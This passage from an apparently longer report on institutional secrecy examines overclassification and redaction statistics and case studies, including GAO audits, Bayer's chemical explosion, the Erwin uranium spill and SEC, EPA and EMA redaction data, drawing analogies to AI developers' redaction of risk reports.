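For its 2006 review, GAO examined 111 recently classified documents from five offices that worked directly for the Secretary of Defense. Nobody knew how many classified documents the department held, so GAO did not choose them at random, and the results can't be generalised to the whole department. GAO questioned a classification if the information did not seem to meet the official criteria, the document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently, or the stated reason did not seem to match the content. It separately counted marking errors, which were faults in the labels such as an unmarked paragraph or a missing source.

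| What GAO counted | Documents | Share of the 111 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one marking error | 93 | 84% |
| Classification questioned | 29 | 26% |
| Questioned, and the office replied | 17 | 15% |
| Office agreed that the information was unclassified | 5 | 5% |
| Office agreed that the level was too high | 1 | 1% |

The 84% figure is the most striking but the least relevant to needless secrecy, because a document that properly protects a weapon design still has a marking error if its author forgot to date a source. But some marking errors do matter to the public. A quarter of the documents had improper instructions about when to declassify them, which could keep information secret for longer than necessary.

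The rate of needless secrecy in this sample is probably between 5% and 26%. The upper figure includes every document GAO had doubts about, and the lower one includes only those where the people who classified the information admitted it was unclassified. Two offices never replied about the remaining 12 documents. Even the admitted errors may concern only part of a document, since GAO was often asking whether *all* the marked information needed protection.

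In five of GAO's doubts, the stated reason did not appear to match the content. These are the most relevant to pretext, but an official could have caused the mismatch by picking the wrong category from a list or by trying to hide something. GAO did not try to find out which had happened.

The Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons secrets, did far better. In a second report published the same day, GAO called the department's classification system effective. According to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, the department reviewed 12,000 documents between 2000 and 2005 and found 20 misclassified, or one in 600.

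Some of this difference comes from the method. The Department of Energy checked its own work and counted confirmed errors, whereas outsiders checked the Defense Department's work and also counted classifications they merely doubted. But if we count only the five documents that the Defense offices agreed were unclassified, the Defense Department's error rate is still about 27 times higher. The Department of Energy had detailed guides on what to classify and inspected its sites regularly. At the Defense Department, only 8 of the 19 organisations that GAO examined carried out the required self-inspections. The contrast suggests that good guides and regular checks reduce errors, although nuclear secrets may also be easier to define than diplomatic or military ones.

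The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required the inspectors general of agencies that classify information to evaluate their agencies' practices at least twice. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that he had found no sign of widespread misclassification there, although many officials misunderstood parts of the process. This finding conflicts with Griswold's "massive overclassification", but an inspector who checks whether staff followed the department's guides will not catch a guide that requires too much secrecy.

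Even the number of classification decisions is uncertain. The National Security Agency reported 12.5 million decisions in 2002 and seven in 2003. Officials told GAO that they had counted emails in 2002 but not in 2003. An error rate based on these totals would be meaningless.

### Appeals

Another possible measure is how often officials lose when someone challenges a classification decision. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials and experts, hears appeals from people who have asked an agency to declassify something. For most of its history, the panel has released at least part of the disputed text in more than half of the appeals it decided.

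The share of appeals in which the panel overrules an agency isn't an error rate for all secrets, because people choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 requests and is wrong in 100 of them. If requesters appeal only the 60 most doubtful refusals, and 40 of those are wrong, the panel will overrule the agency in two-thirds of its cases, though the agency was wrong in only a tenth of its refusals. The documents are also often old by the time the panel reads them, so a decision to release a paper in 2020 does not mean that officials were wrong to classify it in 1975. And releasing even one paragraph of a long document counts as a partial defeat for the agency.

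Many appeals never produce a result. ISOO counted more than 1,200 pending in August 2026. More than half were pending because an agency had missed a deadline to respond. An agency can therefore keep a document secret for years without defending its reasons.

### What officials guess

Officials' estimates of overclassification are much higher than the audits' figures. In 2004 a senior Defense Department official told Congress that perhaps half of the department's information was overclassified. GAO noted that the estimate included information classified at too high a level, such as Top Secret instead of Secret. Officials would still have been right to withhold that information, so the estimate did not mean that the department could publish half its secrets.

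Later speakers often dropped such qualifications. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway 2021) quotes the chairman of a House committee, who said in 2016 that by various estimates 50% to 90% of classified material was "not properly labeled". In 2022, Gorsuch gave the same range for material that former officials said did not merit classification. Improper labelling is very different from unwarranted classification. In GAO's sample, 84% of the documents were improperly labelled in some way, but GAO questioned the classification of only 26%.

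The estimates still have some value because they come from people who have handled many classified documents and gain little by criticising the system they worked in. But they aren't based on samples, and the people making them rarely define what they are estimating. That may explain how the Moynihan Commission collected both official estimates of a tenth and a former official's estimate of nine-tenths.

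Gorsuch also cites a rise from 5.8 million classification decisions in 1996 to about 49 million in 2017. The figures don't show whether officials are wrong more often, and given the National Security Agency's experience with emails, they may not reliably show that officials classify much more often.

### The mosaic argument

Defenders of secrecy reply that a harmless-looking passage can still be dangerous, because an enemy can combine it with others like it. Lawyers call this the *mosaic argument*. Aldisert raised it in a footnote in *Herring*, although the ruling did not depend on it. He wrote that if the court had needed to decide whether the details about the mission were sensitive, it would have owed the government some deference, because it was nearly impossible to know which apparently trivial details would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier. A squadron's name, for example,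 means little by itself, but a spy who already knew where the squadron was based and which company's engineers visited it might have worked out what it was testing.

The argument is sound in principle, and an auditor who reads one document at a time could miss a danger that comes from combining several. But officials can use it, like the anti-circumvention argument, to withhold almost any fact. An official who relies on it should at least be able to tell a cleared reviewer what the other pieces are and what an enemy could learn by combining them.

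Consistency is a simple check on whether officials really had a mosaic in mind, because a detail that is dangerous in combination with others should be hidden everywhere it appears. The Pentagon Papers censors cut a footnote in one place and printed it in another, which protected nothing. GAO found ten cases in which a single document seemed to treat similar information inconsistently. Such inconsistency suggests carelessness or habit more than a considered judgement about what an enemy could piece together.

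### Hindsight

Defenders also argue that it is unfair to judge an old secret by what we know now. The district court in *Herring* reasoned that officials fifty years earlier had understood the danger of disclosure better than a layperson could today. They were predicting that danger during the Cold War, without knowing how it would end.

This is a good reason to be careful with old files such as the crash report, which Loether read half a century later, when B-29s were long obsolete. It is a much weaker objection to GAO's review, which covered documents less than three years old, and it doesn't apply to the 1947 memo. In *Reynolds*, the best evidence of over-redaction also dates from the time of the case, when the Air Force itself offered to let the survivors explain the crash.

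Hindsight can also make justified secrecy look unnecessary. If secrecy prevents an attack, nobody may ever find out, and an auditor will see only a document that never seemed to matter. Auditors should therefore judge whether the danger was reasonable to expect when the official made the decision, not whether it came true.

### From governments to companies

None of these percentages measures how often AI developers misuse hazard claims. The figures vary between departments by a factor of more than 20, so there is no single government rate to apply to AI companies, which also work under different rules and incentives than government departments do.

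The pattern in *Reynolds* is easier to apply to AI companies. An institution has a document that contains a few sensitive details and a long account of its own mistakes, and it withholds the whole document because of those details. An AI developer could do the same with a report on a failed safeguard. We can ask of a company, as of an air force, whether it could have removed the dangerous sentences and published the rest. The distinction between a wrong label and needless secrecy also applies to both. For example, METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions had the wrong label, but this did not by itself mean Anthropic should have published the text.

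American officials may not classify information to restrain competition, but companies are entitled to keep secrets from their competitors. A developer with a valuable training method can therefore honestly say that it is protecting its business, so it has less need of a false hazard claim than an official with no lawful reason for secrecy. It might still prefer to claim a hazard, because protecting the public sounds better than protecting a commercial advantage. Officials rarely face that temptation because they have few commercial competitors.

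A company also has no general duty to open its files. Loether could read the crash report because the Air Force had declassified its old accident records. Federal agencies must also review many of their historical documents by fixed deadlines. An AI developer can keep a redaction forever or delete the original once the law allows. So even if companies use pretexts as often as government does, we should expect far fewer of theirs to be exposed.

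Government secrecy also comes largely from copying earlier classification decisions. Less than 1% of the Defense Department's classification decisions between 2000 and 2004 were original, and more than 1.8 million people with security clearances could make derivative ones, which carry existing markings into new documents. Many needless secrets at the department could therefore have come from an old marking that nobody questioned. Far fewer people probably handle a developer's risk report, so a bad redaction there is less likely to come from habit and more likely to be one manager's deliberate choice. The report is also easier to audit because a reviewer can check every redaction instead of a sample.

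But an audit of redactions would miss embarrassing facts that the developer left out of the report. The Air Force wrote its crash report for its own use, before anyone had sued, and had good reason to record the crew's mistakes. A developer writes a risk report knowing that the public will read most of it, and can omit a failure instead of redacting it. A reviewer could find such omissions only by comparing the report with the company's internal records, such as test logs and incident reports.

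## Cases where security secrecy shielded a company

Companies rarely have to open their files, but a fatal accident or a lawsuit can make some of the contents public. The records of a chemical explosion, a uranium spill and a weak car lock are detailed enough to compare what a company or its regulator kept secret with what they needed to keep secret.

### Bayer and the chemical plant explosion

A steel tank burst late on August 28, 2008, while workers were restarting a pesticide unit at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The explosion killed two workers and threw the tank, which weighed more than 5,000 pounds empty, about 50 feet. Another tank, about 80 feet away in the opposite direction, held 13,800 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. John Bresland, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal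 agency that investigates chemical accidents and reports the causes to the public, told Congress that the direction the burst tank flew was a matter of chance (*Testimony of John S. Bresland*, 2009).

The Board's investigators found that Bayer's managers had long known about one of the problems. A heater was too weak to bring the tank up to its required temperature, so operators routinely bypassed three safety devices that would have stopped pesticide from flowing into it. Bayer's own procedures warned of an explosion if the pesticide made up more than 0.5% of the mixture, and on the night of the accident it may have reached 20%. According to Claims Journal (2011), the Board's final report also criticised an inadequate safety review.

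Bayer tried to limit what the Board could tell the public by invoking the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, a law meant to protect ports from terrorists. The Act applied because the plant had a barge terminal. It restricts the publication of "sensitive security information", and Bayer's lawyers argued that this could include documents written to comply with ordinary safety rules if the plant's security assessment referred to them. Bresland warned that companies would respond by putting every document they could into their assessments.

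Bayer's reasons are unusually easy to trace because a congressional subcommittee obtained some of the company's internal papers. The dates below come from Bresland, the company's testimony, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's published hearing record, *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012).

| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 13 | An internal presentation gives one specific reason for seeking confidentiality: the Board might use the information to recommend storing less MIC, or none |
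| January 15 | Investigators ask about MIC stocks and alternatives, and Bayer starts studying the security law |
| About a week later | Bayer concludes that it can't refuse the Board information but may be able to stop the Board from publishing it |
| February 12 | Bayer tells the Board that many documents it has already handed over contain sensitive security information |
| February 23 | Bayer's outside lawyer tells the federal workplace safety regulator to be "liberal" in removing such information |
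| March 19 | Original date of the Board's public meeting, which Bresland postponed to examine Bayer's claims |
| April 21 | Bayer's chief executive testifies to Congress |

Bayer eventually marked about 2,000 pages. Its 24-page list of the marked documents included insurance audits and a map of the plant. On February 23, the lawyer advised striking out references to any equipment, piping or document involving MIC or chlorine. Rear Admiral James Watson of the Coast Guard, which applies the law at waterfront plants, read this advice at the hearing and said it did not seem to fit any of the law's 16 categories of sensitive information.

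The Coast Guard also checked the slides for the Board's public meeting. According to Bresland, it removed one detail, the time of day when MIC moved through the plant. An attacker could use it, so Bayer's security claim had some basis. But the Board was still able to publish the rest of its account of the accident, including the weak heater and the bypassed safety devices.

This comparison covers only the slides, because the Coast Guard had not reviewed the 2,000 pages. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, testified that outside lawyers had found sensitive information in only 12% of the documents Bayer sent them. The questioning that followed did not establish whether he meant the documents Bayer had already marked or everything it had given the Board. If he meant the marked documents, 88% of the markings were wrong, but if he meant everything, the number of wrong markings can't be calculated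 from his figure.

In *Statement of William B. Buckner*, Buckner conceded that Bayer had acted partly from "a desire to prevent that public debate from occurring in the first place", referring to debate about methyl isocyanate (MIC). Bayer had wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid pressure to store less of the chemical or stop making it.

He also said in Bayer's defence that the company had legitimate security concerns, and that secrecy rules would have kept it from fully explaining its safety measures in a public debate. He said Bayer had given the Board the information about MIC and had never asked it to cancel the meeting, which a Board official confirmed. But the information is of limited use if the Board can't publish it, because the Board can't order a company to change anything. Bresland said its only real tool was the concern of the public, Congress and others who read its findings.

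The January 13 presentation suggests that Bayer would not have sought secrecy without the business reason. It included that reason two days before the exchange that, by Buckner's account, led the company to study the security law. When the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, told him that nobody had been concerned about national security before then, Buckner replied, "Not before that time, because we didn't really understand it." The security claim was at least partly a pretext, because Bayer was already looking for a way to keep MIC out of the debate, though it may have come to believe that some of its information was dangerous.

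It took several outsiders to establish this. Bresland had worked in the chemical industry for 35 years and could see that Bayer had marked ordinary safety documents. The Coast Guard could judge what would help an attacker. But neither could have proved the motive from the marked pages. To prove it, the subcommittee needed the internal presentation and Buckner's testimony. Its staff reviewed more than 200,000 pages and interviewed more than 20 people.

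The penalties encouraged Bayer to mark too much information as sensitive, much as they encourage officials to overclassify. Watson said that a company could be penalized for failing to mark sensitive information, but he didn't know of a penalty for marking too much. Stupak said there was none. Bresland, however, feared that he and his investigators could lose their jobs if they published something that turned out to be sensitive.

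Even an unsuccessful claim can delay an agency's other work. The Board had only 37 staff, and Bresland said the dispute had basically put its investigation of a fatal explosion at a Georgia sugar refinery on hold. By the start of July 2009, a West Virginia senator had introduced a bill to stop chemical companies from using false security claims in this way, according to SEJ's *Rockefeller Introduces Bill To Outlaw Bayer Chem-Secrecy Ruse* (2009).

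### The uranium spill in Erwin

On March 6, 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution spilled at Nuclear Fuel Services, a private company in Erwin, Tennessee, that made fuel for the Navy's reactors. If enough of this uranium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. An Associated Press report, reprinted in Green Nuclear Butterfly's *NRC cover up of potential criticality* (2007), described the spill as a near miss for such a reaction. The spill injured no workers, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*.

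People living near a nuclear plant did not learn of a spill there for 14 months. Wald (2007) reported in the *New York Times* article *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* that the plant had closed for seven months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then changed the terms of the company's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. Nobody requested one, because the commission had stamped the document announcing this right "official use only" and kept it from the public.

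The stamp came from a policy that the commission had adopted in August 2004. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy*, the commission adopted it after protected information about the Navy's nuclear programme was found on the commission's website. CBS News reported that the commission responded by sealing every document about Nuclear Fuel Services and one other company, BWX Technologies, including more than 1,740 that had been in its public archive. It also sealed the papers explaining the policy. Redaction would at least have shown people in Erwin that some text was missing, but with whole documents sealed, they had no way of knowing about the spill or the policy and so could not question either.

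The spill became public because the commission had to send Congress an annual report on serious incidents. Even then, according to a copy of the *Times* article on the blog spacetimecurves (2007), the commission would not have told Congress which plant was involved without the efforts of one commissioner, Gregory Jaczko. Jaczko named the company in a public memo and pointed out that an informed person could already have identified it from other public documents. Withholding the name would therefore have given little protection against a capable spy, while making it harder for local people to learn about the spill.

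In June 2007 the commissioners told their staff to reconsider the policy, and in July they released the order that had changed the company's obligations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007) stated that the order "does not identify current security issues". This is close to an admission that the commission had redacted too much, because it had issued the order only months earlier. It also released a partly redacted transcript of a closed meeting with the company, and could presumably have released other safety documents with redactions from the start.

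It is much harder to argue that the policy was a pretext for hiding the spill, because the commission adopted it 19 months before the spill and applied it equally to BWX Technologies, which had suffered no comparable accident. The original reason, protecting information about the Navy's fuel, was plausible. Officials were at fault for applying the policy to whole companies instead of to the sensitive information, and for continuing to apply it after an accident that local people had good reason to know about.

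It is not established whether Nuclear Fuel Services sought the secrecy, objected to it or simply obeyed. Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2007) attributes the withholding of incident reports to an order from the Department of Energy, not to a request from the company. The company's letters to the commission might show its position, but Knoxnews' *Erwin uranium spill cloaked in secrecy* (2007) reports that the policy covered most of the correspondence between them. The company clearly benefited, since it avoided more than a year of public criticism, but this isn't evidence that it sought the secrecy.

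### Volkswagen and the car key chip

In 2013 three researchers were preparing to publish a paper about Megamos Crypto, a chip that Volkswagen and other carmakers used in immobilisers. An immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it recognises a chip in the key. The researchers had found weaknesses that could let a thief bypass this check, and their paper described the chip's secret algorithm. Testing commercial security products without an invitation is common in this field, according to an analysis quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2013).

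Volkswagen and Thales, which IPKat's *Rihanna tops* (2013) describes as a maker of security products, argued in the High Court in London that the algorithm was confidential and that publishing it would help car thieves. They asked the court to block only the unedited version of the paper, but the researchers insisted on publishing the paper in full. Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on June 25, 2013. The researchers it bound included Flavio Garcia, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*.

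The hazard was real. The chips were in cars and keys already in use, so Volkswagen could not fix the flaw with a software update. The researchers reasonably replied that they had extracted the algorithm from software for programming car keys that had been available online since 2009. A determined thief could have done the same. But extracting an algorithm from a finished program takes skill, and a paper explaining both the algorithm and its weaknesses would have saved a thief a lot of work.

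The paper appeared in 2015, after long negotiations, without one sentence that described a component of the chip's calculations. Everything else, including the finding that the chip was weak, became public.

If removing one sentence was enough in 2015, it might have been enough in 2013. Many of the same cars were still on the road, and their chips were no stronger. On this view, car owners and other researchers waited two years for information they could have had almost immediately.

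Volkswagen could argue that the delay reduced the danger by giving carmakers time to choose better chips for new models. The final edit was also negotiated, and Volkswagen may have accepted a smaller cut than it thought safe because it was tired of the dispute or expected to lose at trial. Both sides accepted the final version, but it may not have been safe to publish.

The injunction doesn't settle the question either. The analysis quoted by barnoldlaw stressed that the decision was preliminary and that evidence at a full trial might have changed the court's assessment. Because publication is irreversible, a judge has good reason to order a short delay while experts look for the smallest cut that would make publication safe, but much less reason to allow a delay of two years.

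The court's public decision in the lawsuit also revealed to any thief who read it that researchers had found a way to attack the chip. After that, the injunction could protect only the details of the method. An AI developer in a similar position could admit that a safeguard has failed while withholding the instructions for defeating it.

There is no good evidence that Volkswagen's concern about theft was a pretext. The company had an obvious commercial interest in avoiding embarrassment and expensive repairs, but even without that interest it would have had a reason to keep the algorithm from thieves. The stronger criticism is that the two sides took two years to agree on a cut that they could perhaps have settled in a few weeks.

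### What cases can't tell us

The Bayer case shows that a company can use a security law partly to avoid public criticism. The January 13 presentation was valuable evidence of this mainly because it recorded a business reason before anyone had studied the security law, which made that reason hard to explain away. If the manager had raised the concern only in conversation, the subcommittee might have found only that the company marked too many pages.

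For this reason, the lack of evidence of pretext in the other two cases is only mildly reassuring. Volkswagen resolved its dispute by agreement, so no trial examined its motives. In Erwin, the public focused more on the commission's policy than on what the company had wanted.

Cases like these can't show how common pretext is, because no one can study the cases in which a company successfully concealed its motive. The public would know of ten cases if companies had made 1,000 pretextual security claims and outsiders had exposed 1% of them, or if companies had made only ten and outsiders had exposed them all.

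Honest claims rarely produce cases either, because Congress is unlikely to hold a hearing about a company that was right to withhold technical details. We therefore don't know how many pretexts remain hidden or how many honest claims to compare them with. To estimate how often security claims are pretexts, researchers need a sample of redactions selected without regard to whether something went wrong. Statistical studies of company filings try to provide one.

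The known cases also came to light in unusual ways. Bayer's involved two deaths, a federal investigation and a subcommittee that could question the chief executive under oath. The Erwin spill was serious enough to require a report to Congress. A doubtful redaction in an ordinary company document is unlikely to receive anything like this scrutiny, so pretexts that hide smaller failures are probably even less likely to be discovered.

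## Statistical studies of what companies redact

Companies listed on American exchanges must publish their important contracts, but they often remove prices, deadlines or technical details. These filings give researchers many redactions to study from companies that had no accident and no hostile hearing. Researchers can seldom read the missing text, so they compare companies that redact with companies that don't. Staff at two regulators, one for chemicals and one for medicines, can read the text a company wants withheld before deciding whether its claim is justified. All these companies claimed commercial confidentiality, so their redactions are evidence about AI developers' hazard claims only by analogy.

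### Redacting with permission

Until 2019, a company that wanted to black out part of a contract had to ask permission from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to the Wake Forest Law Review, the application was fairly arduous, and the company had to justify each piece of text it removed. The text qualified only if publishing it would harm the company's competitive position and it was immaterial to investors, meaning that it was not substantially likely to change their overall picture of the company. *Do firms follow the SEC’s confidential treatment protocols?* (Saavedra, 2023) notes that the SEC usually approved these requests.

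Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, studied how investors reacted to contracts redacted with the SEC's permission. Share dealers who suspect that some traders know more than they do protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Verrecchia and Weber found that when companies redacted, the part of the gap due to this suspicion grew and fewer shares changed hands. Companies in competitive industries redacted more, as they would if they were protecting secrets from rivals, but so did companies that were losing money. Some of the latter may have been hiding bad terms, while others may have been young drug companies whose licence agreements were their main asset.

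*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) describes a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. These companies tended to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition than the rest.

These companies redacted information even though it was expensive. After the researchers allowed for other known causes, the companies' shares rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than shares of companies that disclosed everything. The average rise was about 21%. A large first-day rise means that a company sold its shares too cheaply. On a $100 million sale, an extra seven points means that roughly $7 million went to the first buyers instead of the company. Investors seem to have demanded a discount for the missing information,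 as the theory of costly disclosure predicts.

Over the next three years, the redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. Boone takes this as evidence that redaction protected a competitive advantage. Insiders also sold their shares more slowly, whereas insiders who knew that the hidden text was bad would have had a reason to sell quickly. But companies with good products might have prospered without redacting anything. The group could also outperform its industry on average even if, for example, 80 of 100 redacting companies were protecting valuable secrets and the other 20 were hiding poor contracts.

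### Looking for bad news

Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, looked for signs of such a minority. They based their measure of bad news that managers knew and the public did not on short selling. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, and profit if they can buy them back at a lower price. They often know much of what managers know. The researchers took the level of short selling in each company and removed the part that factors other than bad news could explain.

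The researchers summarise several checks they ran on the measure on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. When the measure was high, the company's shares later did badly, its insiders bought less stock, and it was more likely to have published inflated accounts that it later had to correct.

Companies that scored high on this measure filed more redaction requests in the following quarter, even after the researchers controlled for competition. The link was stronger where chief executives had more of their wealth tied to the share price, lawsuits were less likely and large investors monitored the company less closely. Profits and share returns were poor after requests made when the measure was high, and good after requests made when it was low. Bao, Kim and Su conclude that some redactions protect secrets and others conceal bad news.

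A company in trouble may also have more to fear from its competitors, or may sign more contracts that contain secrets, such as licences and emergency loans. The researchers' controls for competition only partly account for this. One of their examples is Tesla, which made almost 3,000 redactions over two quarters of 2017 in which it lost $955 million. But Tesla was then starting production of the Model 3, so it may well have had suppliers' prices to protect.

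The result also can't be used to estimate what share of redactions hide bad news. The same link could appear if a few troubled companies redacted heavily or if many of them redacted slightly more. And a contract with a terrible price is both bad news for investors and useful to a competitor, so a company could have concealed bad news while giving the SEC a true reason.

Companies may also want to hide information from their workers. Yoo (2019), in *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, found that companies redacted more when wage talks with a union were about to begin. This method addresses one of the problems above, because the timing of talks depends on when the old wage agreement expires, and a company can't easily move that date to suit its other business. There is also no obvious reason for the threat from competitors to grow just before that date. The SEC's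 rules did not recognise harm from a company's own workers as a reason for redaction, so a company with this motive had to claim competitive harm.

Other companies left out information without asking the SEC. Saavedra collected loan agreements by hand and found that almost 73% withheld information about fees, usually by referring to a separate letter that the company did not publish. Fewer than 1% mentioned a request to the SEC. Saavedra obtained seven of these letters and estimated that the hidden fees cost borrowers about 1.1% of the loan a year, on top of an average interest margin of 2.8%. Seven letters are too few for a reliable average, and putting the fees in a separate letter may exploit the rules without breaking them. But a count of marked redactions alone would have missed almost everything the companies withheld from these agreements.

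Saavedra suspects that lenders prompted much of this redaction because they did not want other customers to see what they charged. AI developers also sign contracts with suppliers, customers and testers, any of whom might ask them to keep a passage secret.

### The end of prior approval

Since April 2, 2019, companies have been able to redact their contracts without asking the SEC first. WilmerHale's *Confidential Treatment Process Gets Easier* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, notes that the tests for what they could redact stayed the same. A company still had to mark each redaction and state on the first page that the redacted text was immaterial and would cause competitive harm if disclosed. In 2020 the SEC dropped the competitive harm test, according to Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*, so a company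 could redact information that was immaterial and of a type that it customarily and actually kept private.

This is the closest available test of the system AI developers use for their risk reports, in which the company itself decides what to remove, marks the gap and gives the reason. If SEC approval had been preventing unjustified redactions, they should have become more common after 2019.

In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) studied contracts from before and after the change. They considered the SEC's two original tests contradictory, since anything that would help a competitor probably matters to investors too. The sample for the earlier period was filings between January 2007 and April 2019, according to *Redacted* (2023), an article from Yoon's business school, SMU Cox. Share prices took longer to absorb new information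 in the year after a redacted contract than after an unredacted one. Insiders also traded more shares immediately after their company filed a redacted contract. If the hidden text had been immaterial, knowing it should not have given them a reason to trade.

After the change, companies redacted 23% more often. Suppose they redacted 100 contracts before it and 123 after. If only the extra 23 redactions were unjustified, they would make up about 19% of the later total. But companies may have had good reasons for the extra redactions and previously not found them worth the paperwork. The companies most likely to start redacting were profitable and spent heavily on research, so they probably had secrets to protect. Some of the original 100 may also have been unjustified, since the SEC approved most requests.

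The evidence on whether the extra redactions hid anything important is mixed. Insider trading around redacted contracts became more pronounced after 2019, which suggests that companies were hiding more of what investors would want to know. But share prices did not become slower to reflect new information, although we might have expected them to if companies had begun to conceal a lot of it.

More recent evidence points towards abuse. Han's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments*, found that after the 2019 rule change, companies' redactions became less closely associated with competition and more closely associated with needlessly complicated financial reports. Companies that redacted more after the change were also more likely to later alter business decisions to make their profits look better, and their auditors charged them higher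 fees.

Han's result is what we would expect if companies had begun to use redaction less to protect secrets and more to make themselves hard to understand. The evidence is indirect, because a confusing annual report does not prove that a particular redaction was dishonest. The rule also changed for every company at once, which left no similar group under the old system for comparison. The pandemic began within a year of the change, and the SEC loosened its tests soon after, so later changes in behaviour could have several causes.

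### Claims about chemicals

American chemical companies must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about their products, but can claim that details such as a chemical's name, structure or use are confidential. Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016, companies have had to justify most of these claims, and the EPA has had to review claims that hide the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of most others. It chooses that quarter by taking every fourth submission, so it does not single out companies it already suspects.

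The EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers 10,693 cases decided by April 1, 2025, each of which can contain several confidentiality claims. The EPA approved every claim it reviewed in 61% of cases, refused every one in 28% and gave a mixed decision in the other 11%.

That rate has changed a great deal. The table uses earlier versions of the statistics from the EPA and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Each row includes all the cases in the rows above it.

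| Cases received up to | Decisions | All claims approved | Mixed | All claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 25, 2019 | 572 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| June 15, 2020 | 1,581 | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| October 1, 2024 | 10,229 | 62% | 10% | 28% |
| April 1, 2025 | 10,693 | 61% | 11% | 28% |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives about 1,000 decisions made in a single year, and the EPA refused every claim in about 58% of them. The EPA published no explanation with the figures. The jump probably reflects a change in how strictly it judged claims or in which ones it reached first, since chemical companies are unlikely to have become so much less honest in 12 months. Of the latest 464 decisions, which the EPA added between October 2024 and April 2025, 68% went at least partly against the company.

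Critics had complained that the early reviews were too lenient. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) examined 667 of them and found that the EPA had approved 97.8% in whole or in part. The EPA had explained its decisions in boilerplate so vague that readers could not tell what kind of information it had reviewed, except when the claim concerned a chemical's identity. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that companies make careful claims or that the reviewer approves claims too easily.

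A refusal doesn't prove that the information was harmless to publish, because a company can lose a good claim by justifying it badly. The percentages also leave out 573 cases in which companies withdrew all their claims, and some of those companies may have expected to lose. The EPA's totals imply that about 7,500 cases were undecided in April 2025, but it lists 17,364 as pending.

By law, most claims also expire after ten years, and the first did so in June 2026. EPA (2026) published a list in April of those due to expire between June 22 and July 31. A company that wants to keep its information secret must request an extension and justify the claim again. The EPA can then grant up to ten more years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). If the EPA hasn't finished its review when a claim expires, the information stays secret until it has. The number of companies that don't apply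 will roughly indicate how many of these secrets stopped mattering within a decade.

### Claims about medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the European Union must submit reports of its clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Since October 2016 the EMA has published many of these reports. A company can propose to redact information that is not already public if publication might undermine its legitimate economic interests, but it must justify each proposed redaction in writing. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential.

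EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) counts what happened in the first year.

| | Published | Company proposed a commercial redaction | EMA accepted at least some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 54 | 28 | 19 |
| Documents | 3,279 | 145 | 48 |

Those 145 documents contained 454 separate proposals. The EMA accepted 109 of them, or 24%, and rejected the other 345 as unjustified. Commercial redactions appeared on 134 of the 1.3 million pages it published, or 0.01%. Companies asked to hide very little of what they had submitted, perhaps because they knew that the EMA would check.

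The EMA could give more than one reason for a rejection. The most common, in 216 cases, was that the company had not justified its proposal well enough. In 172 cases, half of all rejections, the information was already public. Claiming that public information is confidential is false, but it suggests carelessness more than pretext, because a company gains nothing by hiding a fact that anyone can look up. The EMA concluded that companies did not routinely check what was public before proposing redactions. It rejected 57 proposals at least partly because the public interest required publication. These are harder to count as errors, because the company may have been right that publication would harm its business.

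The 76% rejection rate is an imperfect measure of over-redaction. It comes from the first year of a new system, when companies were still learning the rules. The EMA also counted a proposal once for each document it appeared in, so a company that repeated one weak claim in 20 documents could add 20 rejections.

Companies later proposed commercial redactions less often. *Transparency on Clinical Data* (Quigley, 2023), an EMA presentation, covers 46 sets of COVID-19 documents published in 2022. Companies proposed commercial redactions in seven of them, or 15%, compared with 52% in the first year. The EMA accepted some of the redactions in three of the seven. Companies may have learned that weak claims fail, or may have been less willing to look secretive about vaccines during a pandemic. The EMA rejected claims for the same reasons as before, and Quigley advised companies not to redact entire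 paragraphs or pages.

The first-year figures are still the most detailed available. The EMA stopped publishing most clinical reports at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to the Netherlands, and resumed in 2023. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports that the agency published 5,370 documents from 92 applications that year, but its annual statistics don't count accepted and rejected redactions. EMA's *Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) confirms that the agency also doesn't post its decisions on individual redactions alongside the reports.

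### From commercial claims to hazard claims

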